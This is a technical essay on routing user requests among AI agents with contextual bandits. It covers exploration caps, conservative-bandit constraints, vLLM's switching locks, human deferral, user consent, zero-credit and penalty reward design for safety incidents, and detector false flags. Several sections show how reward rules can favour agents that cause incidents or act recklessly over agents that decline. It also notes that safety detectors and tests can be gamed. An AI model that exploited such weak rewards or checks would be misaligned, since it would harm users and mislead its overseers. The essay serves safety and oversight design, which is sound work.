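$$R_T = O\left( d \log\left(\frac{DT}{\lambda\delta}\right)\sqrt{T} + \frac{K\Delta_h}{\kappa r_l} \right)$$

The first term is the regret of ordinary linear UCB with d features, where D bounds the size of the feature vectors and λ is the regularization constant from LinUCB. The second is the regret added by caution. It depends on the baseline's largest possible shortfall from the best choice (Δ_h), the baseline's lowest expected reward (r_l), and a problem-specific constant K. It doesn't grow with T, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times. In Wu and colleagues' earlier result, the corresponding term grows with time.

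That constant can be enormous, however. For Steady and Fast with no context, κ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows roughly 170 million rounds on the baseline, or more than 40 years of traffic. This is a worst-case bound rather than a forecast, but CLUCB is overcautious in practice too. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that CLUCB often plays the baseline for a very long time before it explores. In the paper's simulation without context, an idealized version of the conservative rule that could check the constraint exactly had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. Most of the conservative rule's extra regret therefore came from loose estimates, and very little from the constraint itself.

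Garcelon and colleagues therefore replace the worst-case estimate of past rewards with the rewards the router actually received, minus a margin for chance. The old margin grows with the square root of the number of features, and the new one doesn't. With the 424 features *OrcaRouter* uses, the old margin is larger by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also let the algorithm choose any agent that passes the check, whereas CLUCB considers only its first choice and the baseline.

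The last change is to check the constraint at intervals, perhaps every few days, so a learner that has lost too much can recover before the next check. This works for revenue, since good days can make up for bad ones, but it makes less sense for a deleted file.

Both papers constrain expected reward, so an unlucky series of runs can still push the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards the learner actually receives. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also points out that in multi-step tasks, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. If Fast has left a project in a bad state, Steady's next run on it may fail too, so the router can keep losing reward after it has stopped exploring.

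### A limit on every round

A cumulative constraint lets the router accumulate room for exploration and use it all at once. After 4,900 Steady runs, CLUCB with κ = 0.02 could send 100 requests in a row to an untried agent. The constraint would hold even if all 100 failed, although the earlier runs would not help the users who sent those requests.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the learner to meet the limit in each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) gives the condition as a fraction of the baseline's reward in the same round:

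$$r_{a_t} \ge (1-\kappa)\, r_{b_t} \quad \text{for every } t$$

The stricter rule doesn't have to slow learning much in the long run. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the regret of their UCB version grows as √T log T, and that their Thompson sampling version plays the baseline at most on the order of log T times.

A router with two separate agents may run Fast only where Fast's expected reward is at least 0.9016, but it can't establish that without running Fast. Randomizing gets around this. If the router sends a request to Fast with probability 0.02 and otherwise to Steady, the expected reward for that request is at least 0.98 × 0.92, or 0.9016, even if Fast always fails. The round-by-round constraint then gives the same result as the simplest cap, a 2% chance of exploration on each request. However, this expectation averages over the router's random choice, so it doesn't protect a user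 whose request goes to Fast.

Both kinds of constraint protect reward, so they limit incidents only to the extent that reward reflects them. If the reward is task success alone, they don't limit incidents. Zero credit lowers the reward when an incident occurs, but the resulting limit is very loose. Fast succeeds in 95% of its incident-free runs, so its expected reward stays above 0.9016 until about 5% of its runs involve an incident. At full traffic, that would be around 500 incidents a day, compared with one every ten days for Steady. Even κ = 0, which permits no loss of reward, would allow about 300 a day. "Safe" in this literature means that performance doesn't fall too far below the baseline, and an agent can meet that standard while doing much more harm than the baseline.

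### Why a cap also needs a floor

A floor is a minimum probability or share for each eligible agent. With a cap but no floor, a newcomer's share can drop to zero, which leaves a poor estimate uncorrected.

Wu, Kher and Smyth's target shares act as floors as well as caps, because every agent with a positive target keeps getting tasks and feedback. In their classification experiments, a router that always followed its current estimates, adjusted for the tallies, did about as well as Thompson sampling. They attribute this to the exploration that the shares require. But the smallest share was 20% in the medical-image test they describe most fully, and a 2% share would probably not help as much.

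A floor also makes it possible to evaluate a routing policy that the operator hasn't yet used. This is called off-policy evaluation. Suppose the log holds N requests, with the context x_i, the chosen agent a_i, the propensity p_i and the reward r_i of each. The operator can estimate the average reward of another policy π as

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_i) = a_i\}}{p_i}\, r_i$$

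The sum includes only the requests on which π would have made the same choice as the router, and dividing by p_i makes up for the missing ones. If an agent had a 1 in 50 chance of getting a request, each of its runs counts as 50 requests. No weight can make up for the missing data when an agent had no chance of getting the request, so plain LinUCB's log is of little use here.

If the operator divides the 2% equally among four newcomers, one of which is Fast, each newcomer has a propensity of 0.005 and gets about 50 runs a day, and each run has a weight of 200. With weights this large, one day's log gives an almost useless estimate of Fast's average reward if it handled everything: 0.95, with a standard error of 0.14. Shrinking the standard error to half the gap between Fast and Steady would take about 90 days. In this simple case, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N gives the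 plain average of Fast's own runs, and five days are enough.

Rare events have no such remedy. At this rate, Fast has an incident about once in 20 days. On most days the estimated incident rate is zero, and on a day with one incident it is 200/10,000, or 2%, which is 20 times the true rate. Testing the newcomers one after another would raise the propensity to 0.02 and lower the weight to 50. The total evidence would stay the same, but the operator would get an answer about the first newcomer much sooner.

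A floor can also harm users, because it keeps sending them to an agent that may be worse. At fifty runs a day, Fast is expected to have about 18 incidents a year. A floor should therefore apply only to eligible agents, so that quarantine overrides it, and should end once the operator has enough evidence to decide.

Fast's few runs can also be used either to maximize reward or to evaluate Fast, and these goals can conflict. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that when each agent's share of requests is fixed, a router maximizes reward by giving each agent the requests on which it has the greatest relative advantage. A random sample is better for evaluation, because results from only Fast's most promising 2% of requests would provide little evidence about how it would do on the other 98%.

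### What happens when the newcomer takes over

As soon as Fast has the highest estimated reward, choosing it no longer counts as exploration, and the cap stops applying to it.

With enough data, Fast is bound to overtake Steady in the example, because under zero credit its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, compared with 0.920 for Steady. While Steady leads, the cap limits Fast to 200 requests a day, with 0.2 expected incidents. Once Fast leads, it gets nearly all of the 10,000 daily requests, with about 10 expected incidents, compared with 0.1 if Steady handled them all. The cap then limits Steady, now the exploratory choice, to 200 requests a day.

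The switch can also come very early. With a single kind of request and the LinUCB estimate at λ = 1, Fast's estimate is 12/13, or 0.923, if its first 12 runs all succeed without an incident. That is already higher than Steady's estimate, and the chance of such a start is about 53%. At 200 exploratory runs a day, Fast will therefore more likely than not take over within an hour and a half. Later failures may put Steady back in front, but Fast's traffic has no limit until their results arrive.

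An operator can close this gap by capping the newcomer's share of traffic, whatever the router's reason for choosing it. Kachuee and Lee's broader definition of exploration has a similar effect, because it counts a newcomer's runs as exploratory until someone puts a new policy into production. The operator could then raise Fast's limit in steps. Fast would have one expected incident a day at 10% of traffic and five at 50%. Each step exposes more users to Fast, but it also provides evidence before the next one. The steps help only if someone reviews incidents before raising the limit, because Fast will pass every review based on reward alone.

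vLLM's plans for its router include a review of this kind. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) describes a system in which logged outcomes feed offline training, so that live traffic doesn't silently rewrite the routing policy. Changes then reach users in releases that people can review and roll back.

### Locks on switching and vLLM's proposed tests

Some moments are unsuitable for exploration, even when the router is still under its cap. If each request is a whole job for one agent, the router never switches agents mid-job. But many routers choose a model at every turn, and these need a rule for when they may switch.

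In June 2026, the vLLM project released version 0.3 of its Semantic Router, which vLLM (2026) calls the first production-ready version of its session-aware routing. Two "hard locks" keep the current model in place even if a different model scores higher on the latest message. One applies during a tool loop, when a model has called a tool but hasn't yet received the result, which must go to the same model. The other applies when a session depends on state that a provider stores for one model and that another model can't use. The router may choose again after a pause, set to 300 seconds in vLLM's sample configuration, or when the task changes enough to match a different routing rule.

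The project tested this on 21,600 simulated turns. A router that chose afresh at every turn changed models 9,709 times, and 3,836 of those changes broke a tool loop or lost provider state. The session-aware router made 2,011 changes, none of which did either. The locks forbid exactly the changes that the test counts, so a count of zero is almost true by definition. The comparison with a router that sticks to its first model is more informative. That router lost 0.143 on the project's quality measure relative to choosing afresh, while the session-aware router lost 0.045, so most of the quality loss from sticking to one model seems avoidable. The project calls a change "unsafe" if it breaks continuity, so these results aren't evidence about harm to users.

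If an exploratory pick locks in an agent for the rest of the session, a cap on picks may allow far more activity than the operator intended, unless the router also counts turns or tool calls. The simulated sessions had 18 turns each, so 200 picks that each locked in Fast at the start of a session would lead to 3,600 turns with Fast.

The router's learning component can also switch models, so its choices have to pass the same kind of check. According to vLLM's *Harden the Router Learning runtime contract* (2026), in mid-July the router ran a protection check, applied the learner's adjustment, and then ran a second protection step that governs the switch. The remaining work includes proving that no future learning strategy can bypass those protections.

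On July 5, 2026, vLLM proposed a benchmark for this arrangement. It would run multi-turn sessions and classify the router's behavior as safe exploration, unsafe switching or a missed chance to explore. It would also measure how often protection blocks an unsafe trial and how much the permitted trials improve results. Under the proposal, the benchmark must treat protection policies "as hard constraints, not soft preferences".

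The browser example shows why the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint matters. Suppose Steady is in the middle of a tool loop and the router subtracts 0.2 from every other agent's score. Fast's score drops from 1.25 to 1.05, which still beats Steady's 1.00, so the router switches. A larger penalty would prevent this switch, but a newer agent with a larger bonus might still outscore Steady despite the penalty. A hard constraint makes Fast unavailable until the loop ends. Under the proposal, switching should remain allowed where it is safe and useful, and counting missed chances would expose a router that passes the tests by never exploring. The proposal is a plan for tests and has no results yet.

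### Asking a person

The router can ask a person to choose in an uncertain case instead of giving it to a newcomer or defaulting to the incumbent. In *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound for each request, then measures the distance between that option's upper and lower bounds. If the distance is at least a threshold Δ, a human expert chooses. Otherwise the algorithm chooses on its own.

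In the browser example, Fast has the highest score, with an estimated reward of 0.75 plus or minus 0.50. That interval is 1.0 wide, which exceeds Δ = 0.5, so a person decides. If the router learns only from completed runs, it will stop deferring to a person once Fast has 16 browser jobs on record. Su and colleagues' algorithm also learns from the expert's choices, so it can reduce its uncertainty without observing every outcome.

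They prove that, as long as the confidence bounds are valid, the algorithm never acts alone on an option whose expected reward is more than Δ below the best one. The number of questions is at most

$$Q \le \frac{10 \max\{1, \beta\}\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

where d is the number of features and β a measure of uncertainty that grows only logarithmically with time. Halving the threshold may therefore quadruple the number of questions.

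The results depend on the expert. In a simulation where the expert often made mistakes, the two versions that followed the expert's choices earned less in total than LinUCB. A third version, in which the expert gave the true expected reward of every option, earned more. On three real datasets, one about a robot picking up food and two about medical classification, all three versions generally did better than LinUCB, but the medical tests made the generous assumption that the expert was always correct.

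The thresholds on those datasets were 0.5 and 0.625, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the guarantee allowed the algorithm to choose options far from the best. The guarantee also concerns average reward, so it gives little protection against incidents as rare as Fast's.

Su and colleagues argue that human involvement makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. That seems right when the person can judge the options, as a doctor can judge treatments. But a reviewer choosing between Steady and Fast has no more evidence about Fast's incidents than the router does. Making the reviewer responsible would settle who gets the blame, but it wouldn't make the choice any safer.

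### Who bears the risk, and whether to tell them

Each of these limits sets how much risk the operator may impose, but it is users who get the untried agent. In Kazerouni and colleagues' account, the permitted loss depends on how much risk the manager is willing to take. Users have no say in it. Because the constraint applies to the total across users, small gains for thousands of them can offset a serious loss for one.

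Even under a 2% cap, exploration can account for most of a user's risk of an incident. Someone who makes five requests a day will get Fast about 36 times a year. At Fast's incident rate, those runs carry a 3.6% chance of an incident, twice the chance from all of that user's Steady runs in the year. Exploration is usually defended on the grounds that the users who get the newcomer also get better routing the rest of the time, because of what the router learns. That trade-off is reasonable if the worst outcome is a poor answer, but less so when the runs carry this much risk. The defense is also weaker for someone who uses the service once, and it fails for a third party whose records the agent deletes.

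The exploration method affects who bears the risk. A lottery spreads it evenly, while LinUCB concentrates it on the kinds of request that the newcomer has seldom handled, so people with unusual needs may be in trials more often than others. An operator can limit this by capping exploration for each user or each kind of request.

The main argument for telling users about exploratory picks is that their files and money are at stake, and they can't decline or take precautions against something they don't know about. A user who knew that a new agent was about to clear the browser history might make a backup first. Garcelon and colleagues mention earlier work on incentive-compatible exploration, in which customers have reason to accept each pick given their prior beliefs. Many exploratory picks would fail that standard, since few people would knowingly choose the agent with the lower estimate.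 If an operator stays silent because users would refuse, its claim to have their consent is weak.

The case against notices is partly practical. Companies often change their software without announcing it, and Steady was once untested too. Before the trial, nobody can tell users how large the risk is, so a notice on every exploratory request would worry them without informing them. Notices might also distort the evidence, because users who know they have the new agent may watch it more closely and stop it before it does damage. Fast would then look safer than it will be once the notices end. If users can opt out, those who do have zero propensity (no chance of being routed to Fast), so the results may not apply to them.

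These objections count more against warning users on each request than against disclosure in general. An operator could say in general terms that it tries new agents on a small share of requests, and let users opt out. It would lose little data unless many people did. The case for asking first is much stronger for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and permanent deletions, because the operator would be risking a loss that the user can't recover. If asking isn't practical, the operator can leave those requests out of the trial. This delays evidence about how the new agent handles them, and the operator will still need some evidence before letting the agent take them over.

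## What zero credit teaches the router

Once Fast has the highest estimated reward, the exploration cap no longer applies to it. From then on, only the reward can limit its traffic, so the reward assigned when something goes wrong matters a great deal.

### What an incident costs

Let q be an agent's success rate on incident-free runs and p its incident rate. Under zero credit, its expected reward is

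$$\mathbb{E}[r] = q(1-p) = q - qp$$

The last term is the reward the agent loses through incidents, which equals the incident rate times the reward those runs would otherwise have earned. For Fast the loss is 0.95 × 0.001, or just under 0.001, and for Steady it is about 0.00001. Fast's higher success rate adds 0.03, about 30 times its loss, so Fast still averages 0.949 to Steady's 0.920 despite causing incidents 100 times as often.

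LinUCB updates its statistics the same way after an incident as after an ordinary failure. Suppose Fast, on its fourth browser job, clears the YouTube entries but also wipes the rest of the history. Its score drops to 1.05, as it would after any failure, which is still higher than Steady's 1.00.

Some incidents don't reduce the agent's reward. If it fails the task and also deletes unrelated files, its reward was going to be zero anyway. More generally, an incident reduces expected reward more on easy requests than on hard ones. An agent loses 0.95 on requests where it succeeds 95% of the time but only 0.2 where it succeeds one time in five, even though the harm to the user may be the same.

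The rule works worst when an agent should stop. Suppose some requests are very hard to complete safely. One agent always declines them and explains why. Another always tries, completes them safely one time in ten and causes an incident the other nine. The agent that declines earns 0 and the reckless one averages 0.10, so the router learns to send all these requests to the reckless agent.

OpenAI uses a similar formula that avoids this problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for training language models, r = h · s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation makes s zero, so the reward is zero however helpful the answer was. But h also includes indirect help, such as a clear refusal with safe alternatives. An operator could similarly set Q to 0.3 for a safe and informative stop. The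 agent that declines would then score 0.30, and the reckless one 0.10.

### The tie at 29 successful requests

Now suppose the operator also subtracts a charge c for each incident:

$$r = Q(1-I) - cI, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = q(1-p) - cp$$

Fast and Steady tie when

$$0.94905 - 0.001c = 0.91999 - 0.00001c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{0.02906}{0.00099} \approx 29$$

A charge of 1 equals the value of one successful request, and Fast and Steady tie when the charge for an incident is 29. Over a day, sending all 10,000 requests to Fast instead of Steady gives the operator about 291 more credited successes and 9.9 more incidents, which is also 29 successes for each extra incident. Fast has the higher expected reward below that charge, and Steady has it above. Zero credit corresponds to c = 0. If a successful request is worth 50 cents to the operator, a wiped browser history is priced at less than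 $15 at the tie and at less than 50 cents under zero credit.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* derives a similar threshold for training an agent. The penalty has to exceed the reward gap between the best strategy that breaks a rule and the best one that doesn't. A penalty of 1 worked well in its experiments, but it would have almost no effect in the router, where Fast would still beat Steady by 0.948 to 0.920. An agent in training can choose a strategy that breaks the rule every time, and it then incurs the penalty every time. Choosing Fast over Steady adds an incident to only about one run in 1,000, so the router's penalty has to be about 1,000 times the gap in reward.

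### Where zero falls on the reward scale

The formula r = Q(1 − I) assumes that Q runs from 0 to 1, so that no outcome scores below zero. Many routers also subtract cost and delay, and then zero is no longer the worst score. With its default weights, *OrcaRouter* computes

$$r = 1.0\,g - 0.4\,k - 0.3\,\ell - P$$

where g is quality, k is cost and ℓ is latency, each between 0 and 1. The penalty P is 0.5 if the provider rejects the call for exceeding a rate limit, plus 0.3 if the output is malformed. Neither penalty covers safety incidents. If an operator added zero credit by replacing the whole reward with 0 after an incident, some outcomes would rank as follows:

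| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Success at maximum cost and latency | 0.3 |
| Incident | 0 |
| Call rejected by a rate limit, with no cost or delay | −0.5 |
| Failed call at maximum cost and latency | −0.7 |

The router would then learn to avoid an agent more strongly for being over its quota than for deleting a user's files. Incidents could even raise an agent's average reward. An agent that always runs at maximum cost and latency and succeeds 60% of the time averages −0.1, so every incident that replaces a typical run with a 0 raises that average.

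In Wei and colleagues' router, the effect of scoring an incident as zero depends on how the user weights quality and cost. The two weights sum to 1, and the reward is weighted quality minus weighted cost. If the weights are equal, a perfect answer at maximum cost scores 0, the same as an incident. If the user gives cost more weight than quality, an incident would score higher than that perfect answer.

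The opposite adjustment makes zero credit stricter. Suppose the operator adds a constant m to the reward of every clean run and still records incidents as 0. The expected reward becomes

$$(q+m)(1-p) = m + q(1-p) - mp$$

Apart from the constant, this is the same as subtracting m for each incident. If a clean failure received 30 and a clean success 31, Steady would have the higher expected reward. Zero credit is therefore a penalty, and its size depends on where the reward scale for clean outcomes starts.

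Rewards centered on a baseline have the same problem. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* subtracts a baseline from the task reward, so a run that just meets the basic goal scores zero. On that scale, zero credit would give a violation the same reward as adequate work. The paper avoids this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which lowers it by the size of the penalty wherever zero is set.

With a reward like *OrcaRouter*'s, the operator can set only the quality term to zero and keep the deductions. An incident then scores the same as a failed task with the same cost. The operator could instead give incidents the lowest score on the scale, −1.5. That would rank them last, but only 2.5 below a free and instant success, which is far less than a penalty of 29.

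### Rules that resemble zero credit

An operator might say that an unsafe run "doesn't count" and mean any of several things. Take the fourth browser job again, in which Fast completed the task but wiped the rest of the history. With λ = 1 and α = 1, each rule leaves Fast with a different record:

| Rule | A | b | Estimated reward | Score | Next browser job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero credit | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.05 | Fast |
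| Discard the run | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Fast |
| Charge of 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Steady |
| Charge of 29 | 5 | −26 | −5.20 | −4.75 | Steady |
| Withhold payment only | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | Fast |

If runs with incidents are discarded, the router estimates q, the success rate on clean runs, regardless of the incident rate. An agent with incidents in half its runs and a 95% success rate on the rest would keep an estimate near 0.95, whereas zero credit would lower it to about 0.475. Fast has so few incidents that its long-run estimate is almost the same either way, at 0.950 with discarding and 0.949 with zero credit.

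Leaving out unsafe runs can be reasonable in an evaluation. Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness over safe answers only, but they also report how many answers were safe. A router that learned from the helpfulness average alone would not have that safety count.

Giving a run zero credit for a safety incident keeps the run in the data but combines success and safety in one number. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. An agent that completed 15% of tasks and never broke a policy would earn the same credit as that average. The benchmark therefore also reports how often agents broke each type of policy. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a paper on safer web agents, also reports the completion rate, the compliance rate, and the share of tasks that were both complete and compliant.

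The combined number can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, every model's success rate was 8.8 to 20.0 points lower on tasks with explicit prohibitions, yet the models obeyed the prohibitions on 84.8% to 95.2% of those tasks. An operator who uses zero credit should log Q and I separately, even if the router learns only from their product.

Withholding payment is a different kind of rule, because it affects whoever supplies the agent. If the router still records a success, it goes on choosing Fast, and the only hope is that the supplier makes Fast safer in order to get paid. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, keep payment, reputation and the chance of getting a task as separate quantities. After each task, an agent's reputation ρ moves part of the way towards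 its score S:

$$\rho \leftarrow \lambda\rho + (1-\lambda)S$$

A higher λ makes reputation change more slowly. With λ = 0.9, a score of zero lowers a reputation of 0.50 to 0.45. If reputation has a weight of 1 in the assignment formula, the agent's odds of getting the next task fall by about 5%. S depends on quality and delay, so an incident would lower it only if the operator added a safety term.

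A zero can even have no effect. In Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, an agent whose score w is below a threshold loses reputation according to

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho - \beta w \rho$$

with β = 0.1 by default. If scores run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 lowers a reputation of 0.50 to 0.475, but a score of 0 leaves it at 0.50. The paper's text describes the opposite, with lower scores costing more reputation, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Weak agents did lose reputation in the experiments, which the formula permits as long as their scores are above zero. An operator who adds zero credit to an existing system should check what its update does with a zero.

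### How well the case for zero credit holds up

The most obvious advantage of zero credit is its simplicity. The operator needs only one marker per run and one multiplication, and the learning algorithm stays the same. Someone still has to detect the incident and decide whose record gets the zero.

Zero credit also keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Guan and colleagues' regret proof assumes that the noise in the reward is sub-Gaussian with a fixed scale σ, meaning roughly that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any reward between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ = 0.5. If the reward could fall to −100, the same argument would guarantee the condition only with σ = 50.5. The uncertainty bonus in such proofs grows in proportion to σ, so the router would have to explore far more to keep the regret guarantee.

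But a bounded reward doesn't limit the harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* notes that methods that guarantee zero violations of a safety constraint generally assume each step's violation is bounded. Under zero credit, the recorded loss is never more than one success, even if the agent has deleted a company's only copy of its accounts.

Zero credit still puts a number on harm, although supporters may like it because nobody has to choose one. The router compares averages, so the number it records for an incident determines how much the incident counts against the agent. Under zero credit, that amount is the reward the run would have earned. Any particular charge c would be hard to justify, but the operator doesn't need a precise figure. In the example, every charge above 29 favors Steady, so two people who put the harm at 50 and at 5,000 successful requests would still choose the same agent.

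The last argument, that success can't make up for an incident in the same run, is correct. A small penalty alone wouldn't ensure this. If the reward were Q − 0.5I, a successful run with an incident would earn 0.5, more than a failed run without one. Across runs, however, success does make up for incidents. In 1,000 requests, Fast earns about 29 more credited successes than Steady and causes about one incident, which the router scores as a clear gain.

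### What a larger penalty fixes and what it costs

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* shows that a penalty can change behavior without making an agent useless. In its experiment, a small language model was trained on jobs where it could do more work by calling an outside service more often than the instructions allowed. Before training, the model broke a rule in 27.1% of 48 attempts. Training on task reward alone raised this to 75.0%, whereas training with a penalty of 1 for any violation lowered it to 8.3%. When the instructions allowed more calls, the penalized model used them and did 0.965 of the possible work, compared with 0.834 before training and 0.999 with task reward alone.

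Violations in these tasks were common enough for the model to incur the penalty again and again during training. The router would see Fast's charge only about once in 1,000 runs. A large charge makes the expected rewards come out in the right order, but it also makes each agent's average much noisier:

| Charge c | Fast's expected reward | Steady's expected reward | Standard deviation of Fast's reward | Fast runs needed to tell them apart |
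|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero credit) | 0.949 | 0.920 | 0.22 | 230 |
| 30 | 0.9191 | 0.9197 | 1.0 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 3.2 | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | −0.051 | 0.910 | 32 | 4,300 |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for the standard error of Fast's average to fall to half the gap between the agents, treating Steady's average as known. At 200 exploratory runs a day, the router reaches the wrong answer in little more than a day with zero credit, and the right one in about six weeks with a charge of 100. Raising the charge further helps less and less, because the noise grows along with the gap. Even with an enormous charge, the router would need about 4,000 runs, because it needs a few incidents to estimate how often they happen.

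A penalty also has no effect until the first incident. Fast's first 12 runs are free of incidents about 99% of the time, so it can still take over from Steady within an hour and a half, just as it can under zero credit. If Fast handled all the traffic, it would have its first incident after about two and a half hours on average. A penalty of 100 would then usually be enough to send the traffic back to Steady, but only after someone had suffered the incident.

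After that, the agent may have trouble getting another chance. In the browser example, a charge of 29 takes Fast's score to −4.75, and Fast would need about 100 successes in a row to get back to 0.80. This seems right if Fast is dangerous, but a newcomer as safe as Steady could have the same bad luck on its fourth job and be treated the same way.

The operator also has to choose c. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes checking such choices by working out how much risk a reward function accepts. It compares a car that stays parked with one that sets off and may crash, and finds the crash rate at which the two have equal expected reward. Of the nine published reward functions with enough detail to test, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to not driving at all. None required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American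 aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine was designed for a racing game.

For a router, the equivalent of staying parked is an agent that declines the job and earns 0. Compare it with an agent that causes an incident with probability z and otherwise succeeds. That agent's expected reward is (1 − z) − cz, which is better than declining whenever

$$z < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

Under zero credit, the router accepts any risk short of certainty. With a charge of c = 29, it accepts a risk of up to 1 in 30. An operator who would rather leave a job undone than take a 1 in 1,000 risk of an incident needs a charge of at least 999. Operators can probably say what risk would make them leave a job undone more easily than they can say how many successful requests a deleted file is worth, and that risk determines c.

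The driving paper discusses the objection that a large crash penalty can teach a learner never to move, because that is the safest policy. One of its suggestions is to start with a small penalty and increase it as the driving improves. That seems a poor fit for live routing, because incidents would carry the smallest penalty when the router has the least data on the newcomer. A router also has less need for a small starting penalty, since it can send the work to Steady while it learns.

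The same paper warns against adjusting a reward until the learned behavior looks right, because the result may not carry over to new conditions. If an operator lowered c because a promising new agent was getting too little traffic, c would no longer measure how bad an incident is.

### Minor breaches and severe harm

Suppose two agents each succeed on 95% of clean runs. One fails to ask for a required confirmation in 1 run in 100, and the other pays the wrong account in 1 run in 1,000. With zero credit for either incident, their expected rewards are 0.941 and 0.949, so the router favors the agent that sometimes pays the wrong account.

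Yuan and colleagues' safety score can take intermediate values for borderline or minor violations, so a minor breach loses only part of the reward. But this doesn't increase the penalty for severe harm. If a run with a missed confirmation kept 90% of its credit, the two agents would merely tie, at 0.949.

Training with this graded reward was associated with milder failures. In a comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, outside reviewers rated a third fewer of the new model's answers as clearly unsafe. Among unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the graded score, because the new method also changed the training examples. A router can't make an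 agent's mistakes milder and can only send more work to agents whose mistakes are already milder.

For severe harm to count for more, the reward has to fall further below zero for worse incidents. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, describes several versions. The simplest subtracts the same amount for any collision. Others vary the amount by what the car hit (a pedestrian, another vehicle or a fixed object) or by its speed at impact. A router's operator could set a penalty of 5 for a missed confirmation and 500 for a misdirected payment. The expected penalties would be 0.05 and 0.5 per run, and the router would avoid the agent that misdirects payments.

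Grading incidents by severity has its own drawbacks. The operator has to set several reward values instead of one, and the severity of an incident may not be clear when the reward is due. Whoever grades the incident may also be under pressure to call a serious one minor, especially if the agent is otherwise doing well. Giving every incident zero credit leaves less room for that.

A single marker for all incidents gets harder to use as the operator adds rules. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy applied and 7.1% when five or more did. If every breach earns a zero, breaches of minor rules can account for most of the zeros, and the router can't distinguish them from the few caused by serious harm.

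The benchmark ranks the organization's rules first, then the user's preferences, then the task instructions, and treats only a breach of the organization's rules as an immediate safety failure. As a compromise, an operator could set I = 1 only for those breaches and let lesser ones reduce Q. This keeps the marker simple and reserves the zero for serious cases, but a serious incident still forfeits no more than the credit for one success. The operator can fix that by adding a penalty, unless no number of successful requests would justify the harm. In that case no finite penalty is large enough, and the operator needs a constraint instead.

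## Detecting incidents and assigning them to agents

Penalties and constraints work only on detected incidents. The formula r = Q(1 − I) treats I as known, but in practice its value comes from a detector, such as a program that checks the log or a language model that reads the run. Detectors miss some incidents and flag some clean runs. When incidents are rare, false positives can outnumber true positives many times over.

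### When most flags are false

Suppose the detector catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. If Fast handles all 10,000 daily requests, it causes 10 incidents, and the detector catches 9 of them. The detector also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean runs, so about 9 of the 109 daily flags are real. If Steady handles all the traffic, about one flag in 1,100 is real.

For an agent with incident rate p, a detector with hit rate s and false-flag rate u flags a share of runs equal to

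$$f = sp + u(1-p)$$

This comes to about 1.09% for Fast and 1.00% for Steady. Fast causes incidents 100 times as often as Steady but is flagged only 9% more often.

An operator who knows s and u can work backwards to the incident rate:

$$p = \frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

The result depends heavily on u. If the detector flags 1.1% of clean runs but the operator believes it flags 1%, the formula gives Steady an incident rate of about 1.1 in 1,000, which is higher than Fast's true rate.

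False-flag rates can also differ between agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes SWARM, a simulator in which agents trade and work together. In one experiment, agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly worse on measured harm because the scoring program counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A router that relied on such a detector would send less work to the careful agents.

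Under zero credit, false flags lower Fast's average reward by about 0.0095, and its incidents lower it by less than 0.001. Steady loses about as much to false flags, so Fast still leads, by about 0.940 to 0.911. A large penalty on every flag puts the agents in the right order. But with a penalty of 100, Steady averages about −0.09 and Fast about −0.15, so an agent that declines every request and never gets flagged beats both.

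The assumed detector may be more accurate than a real one. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether an agent's run had ended in a plausible but false answer. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for guessing. The test runs were harder to judge than ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues removed those on which four models fully agreed.

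### Human review and probabilistic labels

The usual remedy for false flags is to have a person check them before the router records a zero. During the trial, when Fast gets 200 requests a day, the detector raises about 100 flags a day, and about one flag in 370 is real. A reviewer could go for days without seeing a real incident and may well start dismissing flags out of habit.

Fast gets only about two of the 100 daily flags, but those two contain two-thirds of the real incidents the detector catches, so a reviewer with ten minutes to spare should start with Fast's flags. The operator then has to remember that reviewers have checked Fast's record more closely than Steady's.

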